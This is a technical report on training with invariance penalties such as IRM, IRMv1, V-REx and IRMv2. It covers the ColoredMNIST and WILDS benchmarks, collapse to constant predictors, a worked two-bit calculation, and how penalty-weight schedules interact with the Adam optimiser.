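# Training with invariance penalties: optimisation conflicts, penalty schedules and multi-objective methods

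## What an invariance penalty adds to training, and how its success is measured

An invariance penalty is an extra term in the training loss. It is large when the model relies on patterns that change from one part of the training data to another, so training favours patterns that stay the same. This is meant to help the model work on data from new sources, such as when a tumour detector trained on slides from three hospitals is used in a fourth. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, because the new data follow a different probability distribution from the training data.

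In 2016 Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published invariant causal prediction, a method for finding relationships that stay stable across environments. The original method applied only to linear models, and the computation it required grew exponentially with the number of variables. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a version that works with deep networks, and most later penalties are variations on it or responses to it.

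### Environments, and what ordinary training does with them

The method needs data divided into environments, each with its own distribution, such as the examples from one hospital, one country or one camera. Practitioners commonly shuffle these environments together before training, which makes the training and test sets similar but destroys the record of what varied between sources.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the loss with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a network can score well by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's. The link between grass and cows is strong in both countries, but its strength differs. Grass is therefore a spurious feature, meaning that its relation to the label changes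 between environments. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in every environment.

Some notation is needed to go further. Let $e$ stand for an environment, $X^e$ and $Y^e$ for its inputs and labels, $f$ for a predictor and $\ell$ for a loss function that measures the error on one example. The risk of $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

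$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all the training examples. When the environments are of equal size, this is equivalent to minimising the sum of the $R^e$. The OOD goal is instead to keep the largest $R^e$ low across all environments that might occur, including those with no training data.

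A small regression problem from the same paper shows how far apart the two goals can be. An input $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and the label $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance. A second input $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, so $X_1$ is a cause of the label and $X_2$ is an effect. The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in the first training environment and 20 in the second.

Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, with a mean squared error of 10 in the first and 20 in the second. With the best weights on both inputs, the error drops to about 0.9 in the first environment (1/11 on $X_1$ and 10/11 on $X_2$) and just under 1 in the second (1/21 and 20/21). Minimising average error therefore puts most of the weight on $X_2$, which is correct for the training data but produces an enormous error in a new environment where something sets $X_2$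 to a million regardless of $Y$. This error grows without limit as $X_2$ increases, so only a predictor that ignores $X_2$ can have a finite worst-case error over all such environments.

Minimising the error in the worst training environment, rather than the average error, does not stop a model from relying on $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a solution of that problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. The method therefore amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments, and using $X_2$ lowers the training error at any weighting.

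### The IRM problem

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the predictor in two. A featurizer $\Phi$ turns inputs into features, and a classifier $w$ turns features into predictions. (The name "classifier" is customary even in regression.) IRM is the search for features on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

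Here $w \circ \Phi$ means the featurizer followed by the classifier, and $\bar{w}$ ranges over all the classifiers that could replace $w$. For squared error and cross-entropy, the two most common losses, the constraint requires the expected label given a feature value to be the same in every environment where that value occurs. The feature $X_2$ fails this requirement because its best coefficient changes with $\sigma^2$.

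The problem is bi-level because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Checking one candidate $\Phi$ therefore means training a classifier to its optimum in each environment, which is impractical inside the training loop of a large network.

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that under certain conditions a solution of the bi-level problem minimises the worst-case risk over all environments. Their version of the problem requires the whole distribution of the label given the features to match across environments. Most of the conditions are mild, such as a feature space with enough dimensions, but one requires every featurizer that is invariant across the training environments to be invariant across all the others too. Nobody can check that demanding condition from the training data. For linear problems, Arjovsky and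 colleagues gave a sufficient condition that requires more environments as the input dimension grows, although two or three were enough in their experiments. The proof by Toyota and Fukumizu also assumes an exact solution of the bi-level problem. It does not cover the approximation that people train in practice, whose solutions can differ from IRM's on a problem with only two binary features.

### IRMv1: the constraint as a gradient

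That approximation, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues first considered the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment. This penalty behaves badly in the regression example, where it jumps at exactly the point where the features become invariant and falls towards zero as the features depend more and more on $X_2$. They chose instead to measure how steeply the risk changes with $w$. This slope is zero when $w$ is optimal, and it varies smoothly.

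This left a loophole. Shrinking the features and enlarging $w$ by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged but drives the penalty to zero. They closed it by fixing $w$ at the number 1.0 and letting $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \,|\, w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

The first term is the ordinary risk. In the second, $w \cdot \Phi$ is the model's output multiplied by $w$, $\nabla_{w \,|\, w=1.0}$ is the derivative with respect to $w$, evaluated at $w = 1.0$, and $\lambda$ is the non-negative penalty weight, which the user chooses. When $\lambda = 0$, the loss is the same as in ERM.

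The derivative measures how the risk changes when all the outputs are scaled up or down. If multiplying them by 1.1 would lower the risk in some environment, the outputs are too small for that environment, and if multiplying them by 0.9 would lower it, they are too large. In both cases the penalty is positive, and if the model is a classifier, its confidence is wrong in that environment.

In the regression example, $\lambda$ has to exceed roughly 40 before the invariant predictor $X_1$ has a lower loss than one that uses only the spurious input $X_2$. The predictor $X_1$ has zero penalty in both environments. A predictor $cX_2$ has zero penalty at $c = 20/21$ in the first and at $c = 40/41$ in the second, so no single non-zero $c$ gives zero penalty in both. But the two values are close, and at $c = 0.97$ the penalties add up to only about 0.7. The risks add up to about 1.9, against 30 for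 $X_1$, so $0.7\lambda$ has to exceed about 28. The predictor that always outputs zero also has zero penalty, and only the risk term adds to its loss.

### V-REx and the gradient-matching penalties

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) uses a simpler quantity. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalised differences between the risks themselves:

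$$\min_{f} \ \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f) + \lambda \,\mathrm{Var}\left(R^1(f), \ldots, R^m(f)\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of training environments, $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of their risks, and $\lambda$ is again the penalty weight ($\beta$ in the paper). A predictor that depends on a spurious feature has lower risk in environments where the feature is more reliable, so its risks differ and the variance is positive. One way to reduce the variance is to raise the risk in the easiest environment. V-REx can therefore increase training risk by design, and Krueger and colleagues argue that good OOD performance may require this.

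V-REx can fail because environments can differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to spurious features. In the regression example, the invariant predictor has risks of 10 and 20 because the label is noisier in the second environment, while a predictor built on $X_2$ has nearly equal risks. V-REx would select the $X_2$ predictor, which is the wrong one, at every $\lambda$. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, V-REx likewise performed poorly when the label noise varied between environments, while IRM succeeded. V-REx did better than IRMv1 when the environments also differed in their mix of inputs, for instance in how often each class of digit appeared.

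Gradient-matching methods such as Fish, IGA and Fishr also minimise risk plus $\lambda$ times a penalty, which is computed by comparing the gradients from different training environments.

### ColoredMNIST and how to read its numbers

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from one synthetic task, which Arjovsky and colleagues built in three steps from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images.

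1. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1.
2. Each label flips with probability 25%. The result is the final label, which the model must predict.
3. Each image becomes red or green. The colour agrees with the final label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of cases in the test environment.

Shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every environment. Colour predicts it with 85% accuracy on the pooled training data, so ERM favours colour, but the test environment reverses the relationship between colour and label. A network that relies on colour and is about 85% confident is overconfident in one training environment and underconfident in the other, and IRMv1 penalises this miscalibration. The network also errs twice as often in the first environment as in the second, and V-REx penalises that difference.

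| Predictor | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 85 | 10 | by construction |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 | Arjovsky and colleagues |
| Chance, or a constant output | 50 | 50 | by construction |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 | Arjovsky and colleagues |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 | Krueger and colleagues |
| Network without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 | Arjovsky and colleagues |
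| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 | by construction |

The realistic ceiling is the accuracy of a network trained without colour. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) remeasured it at 72.1% in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, so a method that scores 70% has closed nearly all of the gap between ERM and this ceiling. A score of 50% is suspect, even though it is almost three times ERM's, because a model that gives the same output for every image also reaches it.

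ERM's score depends on the protocol. Zhang and colleagues, who chose the stopping point by looking at test accuracy, report 27.3% rather than 17.1%. Accuracy above 75% on the standard test environment is a reason to check for leaked test data, since a model can beat the label noise there only by using colour in reverse, which nothing in the training data supports.

### Two wider benchmarks

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Its *get started* page lists ten. In the Camelyon17 task, a model must detect tumour tissue in microscope images from five hospitals. Three hospitals supply about 302,000 training images, one supplies the test images, and the fifth is available for tuning.

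*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, software that compares algorithms on seven image datasets under equal conditions. The first version of the paper compared nine algorithms, and the published version compared fourteen. In that first comparison, no algorithm beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point under any of three model-selection rules.

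DomainBed includes ColoredMNIST, but its main score for the task is not comparable with the table above because it is an average over three runs, each using a different environment as the test set. ERM's 52.0% is the average of 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0%, and only the last comes from the standard test environment, where colour reverses. ERM therefore does far worse than chance on the standard test, although its average is close to chance.

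### Too strong to optimise, too weak to enforce

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the central difficulty with these penalties is that a penalty can be both too strong to optimise and too weak to enforce invariance. They showed both problems on ColoredMNIST. When training started from random weights, all nine methods they tried failed at each of five penalty settings. They then started six methods from a network that already used shape and not colour, with the largest penalty weight in the search range. Test accuracy fell as training shifted the networks back towards using colour.

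The two failures can occur in the same method because the first concerns how training reaches a solution and the second concerns which solution minimises the loss. Even for linear models, the predictors with zero IRMv1 penalty can form several disconnected regions, one of which contains the predictor that always outputs zero, so where training ends depends on where it begins. The second failure arises because, at any finite $\lambda$, a small violation of invariance adds little to the loss. If the violation also greatly reduces risk, the total loss is lower with it than without it. Raising $\lambda$ penalises violations more heavily but makes optimisation harder; lowering it, or delaying the penalty as most practitioners do, has the opposite effects.

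## Recognising and avoiding collapse to a constant predictor

A constant predictor gives the same output for every input. It uses no features, so it uses no spurious ones, and most invariance penalties are zero for it. Training with a large λ can therefore end at a model that satisfies the penalty but has learned nothing, an outcome usually called collapse.

### Why a constant output has no penalty

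Take a model with two classes. Its raw output $o$, the logit, is positive when the model favours label 1, and the logistic function $\sigma(o) = 1/(1+e^{-o})$ converts it into a probability. By the chain rule, the derivative that IRMv1 penalises is the average of each output times the slope of the loss at that output:

$$\nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) = \mathbb{E}_e\left[\, o \cdot \frac{\partial \ell(o, y)}{\partial o} \,\right]$$

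*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) states the IRMv1 condition using an average whose terms are all zero when every output is zero, whatever the labels are. Multiplying these outputs by 1.1, for example, changes no prediction, so it cannot improve the risk in any environment. The V-REx penalty is also zero, because the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ on every example and all environments therefore have the same risk.

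Arjovsky and colleagues knew about the constant solution and argued that the risk term would rule it out. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced ColoredMNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. The only predictors invariant across all the environments in their family are the constant zero and one that uses the digit alone. The digit predictor has the lower risk, so the risk term does favour it, but gradient descent that starts near zero may not reach it.

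### What to look for in the logs

In a collapsed run with two balanced classes, the cross-entropy is near 0.693 in every environment, the penalty is near zero and training accuracy is near 50%. For other datasets, the reference value is the loss of the best constant predictor, which is worth computing before the first run. This loss is 2.303 with ten balanced classes and 0.325 with two classes split 90 to 10. In the 90-to-10 case, the constant predictor is 90% accurate, so a collapsed model can be mistaken for a good one.

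The training loss and the spread of the logits across a batch are more dependable signs of collapse than the penalty or the accuracy. The penalty is zero for a constant predictor, but also for the predictor that the method is meant to find. Accuracy is a better guide than the penalty but can mislead, because it depends only on the sign of the logit. A predictor that outputs +0.001 or −0.001 according to the digit has a loss of 0.693 but is still 75% accurate on ColoredMNIST. In a real network, a small constant offset in the outputs would outweigh logits of that size and reduce accuracy to chance.

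Test loss, like test accuracy, can make a collapsed model look better than it is. In the two-bit problem with the colour reversed, Kamath and colleagues report a squared loss of 0.5 for the constant zero predictor, which is lower than ERM's 0.985 but higher than the digit predictor's 0.375.

### A calculation with two bits

The two-bit problem is simple enough to show why training can collapse to a constant predictor. The following calculation is original to this report and uses cross-entropy, as the ColoredMNIST experiments do. As in the ColoredMNIST training environments, the digit bit agrees with the label 75% of the time, and the colour bit agrees 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. The loss is the mean risk plus λ times the mean IRMv1 penalty.

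Suppose a predictor uses one bit, which is right with probability $a$, and outputs $+s$ or $-s$ according to that bit. Its risk and penalty in that environment are

$$R(s) = \ln(1 + e^{-s}) + (1-a)\,s, \qquad \text{penalty} = \big(s\,(\sigma(s) - a)\big)^2$$

The digit predictor's risk is lowest at $s = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, where $\sigma(s) = 0.75$ and the penalty is zero. Colour is right 85% of the time on the pooled data, so its best single logit is $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$. The resulting 85% confidence is five percentage points too high in one environment and five too low in the other, so the penalty is $(1.73 \times 0.05)^2 \approx 0.0075$ in both. The last row of the table adds the two logits, as ERM does.

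| Predictor | Risk, colour 90% | Risk, colour 80% | Mean risk | IRMv1 penalty | Variance of risks | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant zero | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Digit | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Colour | 0.336 | 0.509 | 0.423 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 85 | 10 |
| Digit and colour (ERM) | 0.286 | 0.423 | 0.354 | 0.0033 | 0.0047 | 85 | 10 |

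The digit predictor's mean risk is 0.140 higher than that of the predictor using colour alone, so it has the lower loss only when λ exceeds 0.140/0.0075, or about 18.6. A colour predictor can also reduce its penalty a little by shrinking its logit to 1.65, which raises the threshold to about 19.5.

If the model uses only the digit and not colour, the penalty $(s(\sigma(s) - 0.75))^2$ is zero when the digit logit $s$ is zero, rises to a peak of about 0.0041 near $s = 0.52$, and returns to zero at $s = \ln 3$. Between the two zeros, the model uses the right feature with too little confidence, and IRMv1 penalises underconfidence whether or not a spurious feature caused it.

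At $s = 0$ the penalty curve is flat and the risk has a slope of −0.25, so training moves away from zero at any λ. The question is how far it gets. Between zero and $\ln 3$, the slope of the loss is zero wherever

$$2\lambda\, s\,\big(0.75 - \sigma(s) - s\,\sigma'(s)\big) = 1$$

The expression that multiplies $2\lambda$ has a maximum of about 0.0316 near $s = 0.26$. When λ is below about 15.8, no solution exists and the loss falls all the way to the digit predictor. Above 15.8, a local minimum appears, at $s \approx 0.14$ when λ is 20 and close to $2/\lambda$ when λ is large. At λ = 1,000, a model stuck at this minimum has a loss of 0.693 and a penalty below one millionth, which makes it indistinguishable from a constant predictor in a log.

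The barrier beyond that minimum grows with λ. At λ = 10,000, the penalty term adds about 41 to the loss at the peak, while reaching the digit predictor lowers the loss by only 0.13. Training that starts from zero along this line gets trapped when λ is above 15.8, and the digit is favoured over colour only when λ is above 18.6, so any constant λ large enough to favour the digit also traps training.

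These thresholds leave out predictors that mix the two bits. One of these, the ERM predictor, has a lower risk and a lower penalty than colour alone, so the digit predictor beats it only when λ exceeds about 62. No finite λ makes the pure digit predictor the exact minimum, because adding a small colour logit $\delta$ lowers the risk in proportion to $\delta$ but raises the penalty only in proportion to $\delta^2$. At λ = 10,000 the best colour logit is about 0.02, which is harmless, but at λ = 20 it is not small.

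This may be part of why people use such large weights. *Fishr* (Rame, Dancette and Cord, 2021) lists the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues chose for ColoredMNIST by random search over 50 trials, including a λ of about 91,257. The trap still exists at weights in that range when both the digit and colour bits are available. For λ of 1,000 or more, the lowest point near zero has a digit logit of about $2/\lambda$ and a much smaller colour logit.

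The calculation is also limited because it supplies the model's two features directly, whereas a network has to learn them from pixels, and because it uses exact risks rather than estimates from a sample.

Wang, He and Cui (2026) found a similar pattern in another simple model in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*. They studied predictors trained with squared loss, where a feature's effective weight $\beta$ is the product of two trained parameters. In this model, the IRMv1 penalty contains a $\beta^2$ term even for a feature that is equally predictive in every environment, whereas the V-REx penalty depends on differences between environments. In their analysis, a penalty that is second-order in $\beta$ does not stop $\beta$ from growing from zero, but limits how large it becomes.

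For IRMv1, Wang and colleagues also predict that the weight on a feature can change direction as λ rises and then drop sharply at large λ. They observed these non-monotonic paths in experiments with the simple model and with small neural networks. Across the penalties they tested, stable features were weakened at lower λ with 256 training examples per environment than with 8,192. However, the theory describes the solution that training converges to and does not cover how a network learns its features.

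### What happened to networks trained from random weights

When Zhang and colleagues trained from random weights on the full ColoredMNIST images, they applied the penalty from the first step and repeated each run ten times. For most methods they tried five values of λ, from 1,000 to 100,000. They chose both λ and the stopping epoch by test accuracy, which favours the methods.

| Method | Test accuracy from random weights (%) |
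|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0 ± 2.4 |
| Fishr | 53.9 ± 1.5 |
| V-REx | 53.1 ± 2.0 |
| IGA | 51.8 ± 2.1 |
| SD (penalises large logits) | 49.8 ± 0.6 |
| CLOvE (penalises miscalibration) | 43.9 ± 4.2 |

IRMv1 and V-REx both reached about 69% when a phase of ERM came first, so most of the difference comes from the starting point. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of the penalties. They plotted IRMv1, V-REx and SD as heat maps on a two-bit problem with squared loss, where the digit predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and the colour does so 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. All three penalties are low near zero output, which is where a randomly initialised network starts.

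That explanation is plausible for IRMv1, and the calculation above supports it, but it is harder to accept for V-REx. A predictor that uses only the digit has the same risk in both environments at every $s$, so the variance stays at zero from $s = 0$ to $s = \ln 3$ while the loss falls steadily. V-REx has no barrier to cross in that direction, yet it did no better than IRMv1, so a low penalty at zero cannot be the full explanation.

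One possibility is that the loss surface is ill-conditioned. In the two-bit problem, a colour logit $t$ adds $\lambda(0.05t)^2$ to the V-REx loss. At λ = 10,000, the surface has a curvature of about 50 in the colour direction and at most 0.25 in the digit direction, so steps small enough to be stable in the colour direction make slow progress in the digit direction. Zhang and colleagues mention such ravines in the loss surface as an obstacle to training, though they are discussing the path from the ERM solution.

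Alternatively, the network may never learn a usable feature for digit shape. Shape takes many training steps to learn, and a large penalty may dominate the gradient during those steps. Colour is easier to read from the input because it determines which channel holds the digit.

Some of these networks may not have collapsed. A network that follows colour on some images and shape on others can also score about 50% on the reversed test set, and a score of 43.9% suggests some remaining use of colour. The published figures for these runs are test accuracies, which can't distinguish such a network from a collapsed one, though training losses could. No controlled experiment supports any of these explanations, so they remain hypotheses.

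The two-bit calculation suggests a quick check for a stalled run, although nobody appears to have evaluated it. The check is to keep the trained network fixed and fit one number that multiplies all its logits, minimising the ordinary training loss without the penalty. If the loss drops well below 0.693, the network contains a useful feature and the penalty was keeping its logits small. If the loss does not change, the logits contain no useful signal that rescaling could recover.

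The usual way to avoid collapse is to raise λ only after a phase of ordinary training. Arjovsky and colleagues keep the penalty weak for the first 190 steps, and *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports ColoredMNIST runs that start with 400 steps of ERM. In the two-bit example, this phase moves the logits away from zero before raising λ creates the barrier.

### How the penalty depends on the scale of the features

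The size of a penalty can depend on the scale of the features as well as on whether they are invariant, and collapse is one case of this problem. This is easiest to see with squared loss and a linear classifier $w$. Let $w_e$ be the best classifier for environment $e$, and let $G_e = \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi\Phi^\top]$ be the Gram matrix, which holds the average product of each pair of features. Multiplying the features by $\gamma$ and dividing the classifiers by $\gamma$ leaves the predictions unchanged but changes two of the three penalties below.

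| Penalty | Formula | Effect of the rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between classifiers | $\lVert w - w_e \rVert^2$ | divided by $\gamma^2$ |
| Squared gradient (basis of IRMv1) | $\lVert G_e (w - w_e) \rVert^2$, up to a constant | multiplied by $\gamma^2$ |
| Excess risk (IRMv2) | $\lVert G_e^{1/2} (w - w_e) \rVert^2$ | none |

Arjovsky and colleagues rejected the distance penalty, which shrinks as the features grow, so a model can reduce it by scaling them up. In their regression example they kept $w = (1, 0)$ and multiplied only the spurious input $X_2$ by a factor $c$. In the first environment the best weights are $1/11$ on $X_1$ and $10/(11c)$ on $cX_2$, so the squared distance is $(10/11)^2(1 + 1/c^2)$. The $1/c^2$ term makes the penalty jump at $c = 0$. For large $c$ the penalty levels off at about 0.83, rather than approaching zero as Arjovsky and colleagues describe, because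 the error in the weight on $X_1$ remains. Either way, the penalty is smaller for a representation dominated by the spurious input than for one that has almost removed it.

The gradient penalty has the opposite weakness. Holding $w$ at 1.0 only partly corrects it, because the penalty is still small whenever the outputs are small. For one feature of size $s$, the Gram matrix is $s^2$, so the penalty is, up to a constant, the excess risk multiplied by $s^2$, which is 0.0001 when $s = 0.01$.

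With cross-entropy, very large outputs can also push the IRMv1 penalty toward zero. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) shows that this happens when a linear model classifies every training example correctly and its margin grows without limit.

Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, proposed the third penalty in the table and called the resulting method IRMv2. They proved that, under squared loss, it equals the excess risk, meaning the risk of $w$ in an environment minus the risk of the best linear classifier on the same features:

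$$R^e(w^\top \Phi) = R^e(w_e^\top \Phi) + \lVert G_e^{1/2}(w - w_e) \rVert^2$$

The penalty is therefore in the same units as the risk, which makes λ easier to interpret. Khezeli and colleagues also showed that the gradient penalty lies between the excess risk times the smallest eigenvalue of $G_e$ and the excess risk times the largest. If the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the gradient penalty can be tiny even when the excess risk is not.

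IRMv2 also drops the fixed classifier. At each step it fits the classifier to the pooled environments by least squares, then updates the featurizer. In the two-bit problem this removes the barrier along the digit direction, because the classifier compensates for the size of the digit feature. Any non-zero size gives the same prediction and zero penalty.

The excess-risk penalty does not remove constant solutions altogether, because a featurizer that carries no information about the label still has no excess risk. Khezeli and colleagues' recovery theorem for linear models includes this case. Given enough sufficiently varied environments, an invariant classifier either ignores the spurious features or is zero. The method also requires squared loss, and it inverts $G_e$, which is numerically unstable when features are tiny or nearly redundant. Khezeli and colleagues also propose an adaptive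 version of IRMv1 that sets λ in each environment to $1/(\lambda_0 + \lambda_{\min})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $G_e$ and $\lambda_0$ is a constant that the user chooses. The weight therefore rises as the features shrink.

The experiments from 2021 give little reason to prefer either version. On four DomainBed datasets, with settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments, average accuracy was 76.8% for IRMv2, 75.4% for IRMv1 and 77.0% for ERM. On a small synthetic problem modelled on the cows and camels example, IRMv2 had lower error rates in the three environments (0.45, 0.35 and 0.23) than IRMv1 (0.47, 0.52 and 0.47). But this improvement is hard to interpret, because ERM trained on data without the spurious correlation, which should be close to the best possible, had error rates of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.42.

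On the standard ColoredMNIST test environment, IRMv2 reached only 20.9% even with settings chosen on test data, while IRMv1 reached 63.3%. The adaptive version scored 50.2 ± 0.1%, almost exactly the score of a constant predictor.

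## Choosing the penalty weight and when to raise it

Raising λ only after a phase of ordinary training helps to avoid getting stuck near the constant predictor. However, the user then has to decide how long to wait and how large to make λ, and the sudden change in the loss can make optimisation harder.

### Step and ramp schedules

The most common choice is a single step. In the ColoredMNIST code by Arjovsky and colleagues, the weight is 1 for the first 190 steps and about 91,257 after that:

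```
for step = 0, 1, 2, ...
    risk    = mean loss over the training environments
    penalty = mean invariance penalty over the training environments
    weight  = 1 if step < 190, otherwise λ
    loss    = risk + weight × penalty
    if weight > 1:  loss = loss / weight
    update the network from the gradient of loss
```

A linear ramp replaces the jump with a gradual rise:

```
    weight = λ × min(1, step / ramp_steps)
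```

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, kept the 190-step wait in runs of 1,000 steps. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, used a step for small image networks and a ramp for a language model. The settings that people have tried differ widely:

| Task | Training before the increase | λ afterwards | Source |
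|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 190 steps | 10,000 to 100,000 | Ahuja and colleagues |
| ColoredMNIST with extra shifts in the inputs | 50 to 250 steps | 100 to 1,000,000 | Krueger and colleagues |
| ColoredMNIST with a second spurious feature | 100 to 700 epochs of 800 | 0.1 to 100 | Chen and colleagues |
| Camelyon17 | 0 to 10,000 steps | 0.5 to 1,000 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Simulated robot control | 5,000 to 20,000 steps | 0.01 to 10 | Krueger and colleagues |
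| MNLI (sentence pairs) | linear ramp | 0.0001 to 0.01 | Chen and colleagues |

The penalty weights λ span ten orders of magnitude, partly because the penalty has no fixed scale and implementations differ in whether they sum or average it over environments. A value of λ from one paper is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another task.

The evidence for the ramp is weak. In MNLI, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, and pairs that share many words are usually labelled "entailment". Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model for three epochs with a ramped IRMv1 penalty and tested it on HANS, a dataset in which word overlap does not reliably predict the label. Accuracy was 69.1%, against 64.9% for ERM. But their method also reweights the examples to balance the labels, and without that reweighting the same ramped penalty gave 64.3%. The ramped penalty therefore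 had no measurable benefit on its own. It may have been too weak, because at λ = 0.01 the penalty would have to be a hundred times the risk to contribute equally to the loss.

### What the jump does to the optimiser

The last `if` in the pseudocode divides the whole loss by λ. The loss becomes the penalty plus 1/λ times the risk, which has the same minimiser but a much smaller gradient. Under plain gradient descent, this is the same as dividing the learning rate by λ.

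In the two-bit version of ColoredMNIST, for a predictor that uses colour alone with a logit of 1, the slope of the mean risk is about 0.12 and the slope of the IRMv1 penalty is about 0.0135. At λ = 10,000 the penalty term has a slope of 135, over a thousand times that of the risk. Dividing by λ returns it to 0.0135, about a ninth of the slope the optimiser was following before the switch.

Adam, the usual optimiser for these networks, responds to such changes with a delay. For each parameter it stores a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square:

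$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2, \qquad \text{step} = \alpha\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero. A steady gradient of any size gives a step of length $\alpha$, because the scale cancels. It doesn't cancel just after the gradient's size jumps, because $m$ adapts within about ten steps but $v$ takes about a thousand.

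If the gradient grows a thousandfold after 190 steps and then keeps its direction, the updates grow to almost three times $\alpha$ within about a dozen steps. After a much longer first phase, they would exceed six times $\alpha$. These large updates come just after the objective changes, when losing the features it has just learned would harm the network most.

Dividing the loss by λ avoids the long steps but can make the steps too short. In the two-bit example, the gradient falls to a ninth of its former size while $v$ still reflects the old gradients. The steps start at about $\alpha/9$ and have only reached about $\alpha/5$ when a 500-step run ends 310 steps later.

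Resetting Adam at the switch removes both problems. Its averages are cleared, so the first step again has length $\alpha$ in every parameter, whatever the scale of the new gradient. DomainBed's versions of IRM and V-REx reset Adam and don't divide the loss, whereas the original ColoredMNIST code divides the loss and keeps the averages.

A user who divides the loss by λ should check where weight decay is applied. If the optimiser adds it to the gradient separately, the division shrinks the risk by a factor of λ but leaves the decay unchanged. The decay can then outweigh the risk and pull the network towards small outputs, and so towards collapse.

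### Finding a starting value for λ

Some of the guesswork about λ is avoidable. At the end of the ERM phase, let $R_{\text{ERM}}$ and $P_{\text{ERM}}$ be the model's risk and penalty, and let $R_{\text{const}}$ be the risk of the best constant predictor. Consider

$$\lambda_0 = \frac{R_{\text{const}} - R_{\text{ERM}}}{P_{\text{ERM}}}$$

Above this weight, the ERM model has a higher total loss than the constant predictor, and so than any zero-penalty predictor that beats the constant one. In the two-bit problem, $\lambda_0$ is (0.693 − 0.354)/0.0033, or about 100, while the digit predictor's total loss falls below the ERM predictor's at a weight of about 62. Nobody appears to have tested the formula on real data, and it gives only the bottom of a search range, because a model can reduce its penalty by weakening a spurious feature without dropping it.

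Training risks alone are a poor guide for choosing λ. In a ColoredMNIST experiment with V-REx, Krueger and colleagues found that a weight of 100 gave the lowest risk in the worse of the two training environments. Choosing λ by that risk would have missed the larger weights, which made performance more consistent across environments, including ones with a different colour correlation.

Noise can also make a sweep over λ misleading. Zhang and colleagues found that OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 varied erratically with λ for networks pretrained with ERM. The standard deviation over five random seeds was between 6 and 13 points for IRMv1 and V-REx, so a sweep with one run per value of λ could easily misrank the values.

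Settings that work can also be rare. Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations of λ, switching time, learning rate and other settings on ColoredMNIST variants whose environments also differ in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. In one strongly shifted case of each kind, V-REx beat chance in 4.4% of combinations for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades of colour, while IRMv1 did not beat chance in any. These variants are harder than the standard task, but a user with a new dataset does not know in advance how hard it is.

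### When to raise the penalty

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives the most direct advice on timing, in an appendix. On ColoredMNIST, raising λ after about 100 epochs worked best. An exponential decay schedule did significantly worse, although it stayed above 50% accuracy. The appendix gives no other figures for the decay runs.

Krueger and colleagues explain the result with two stages of training. The network first learns predictive features, and the penalty then selects among them. A penalty applied too early has no features to select from, and training moves towards a constant output. If it is applied too late, the network has begun to memorise its training examples, so the losses are small in every environment and the penalty has little left to measure.

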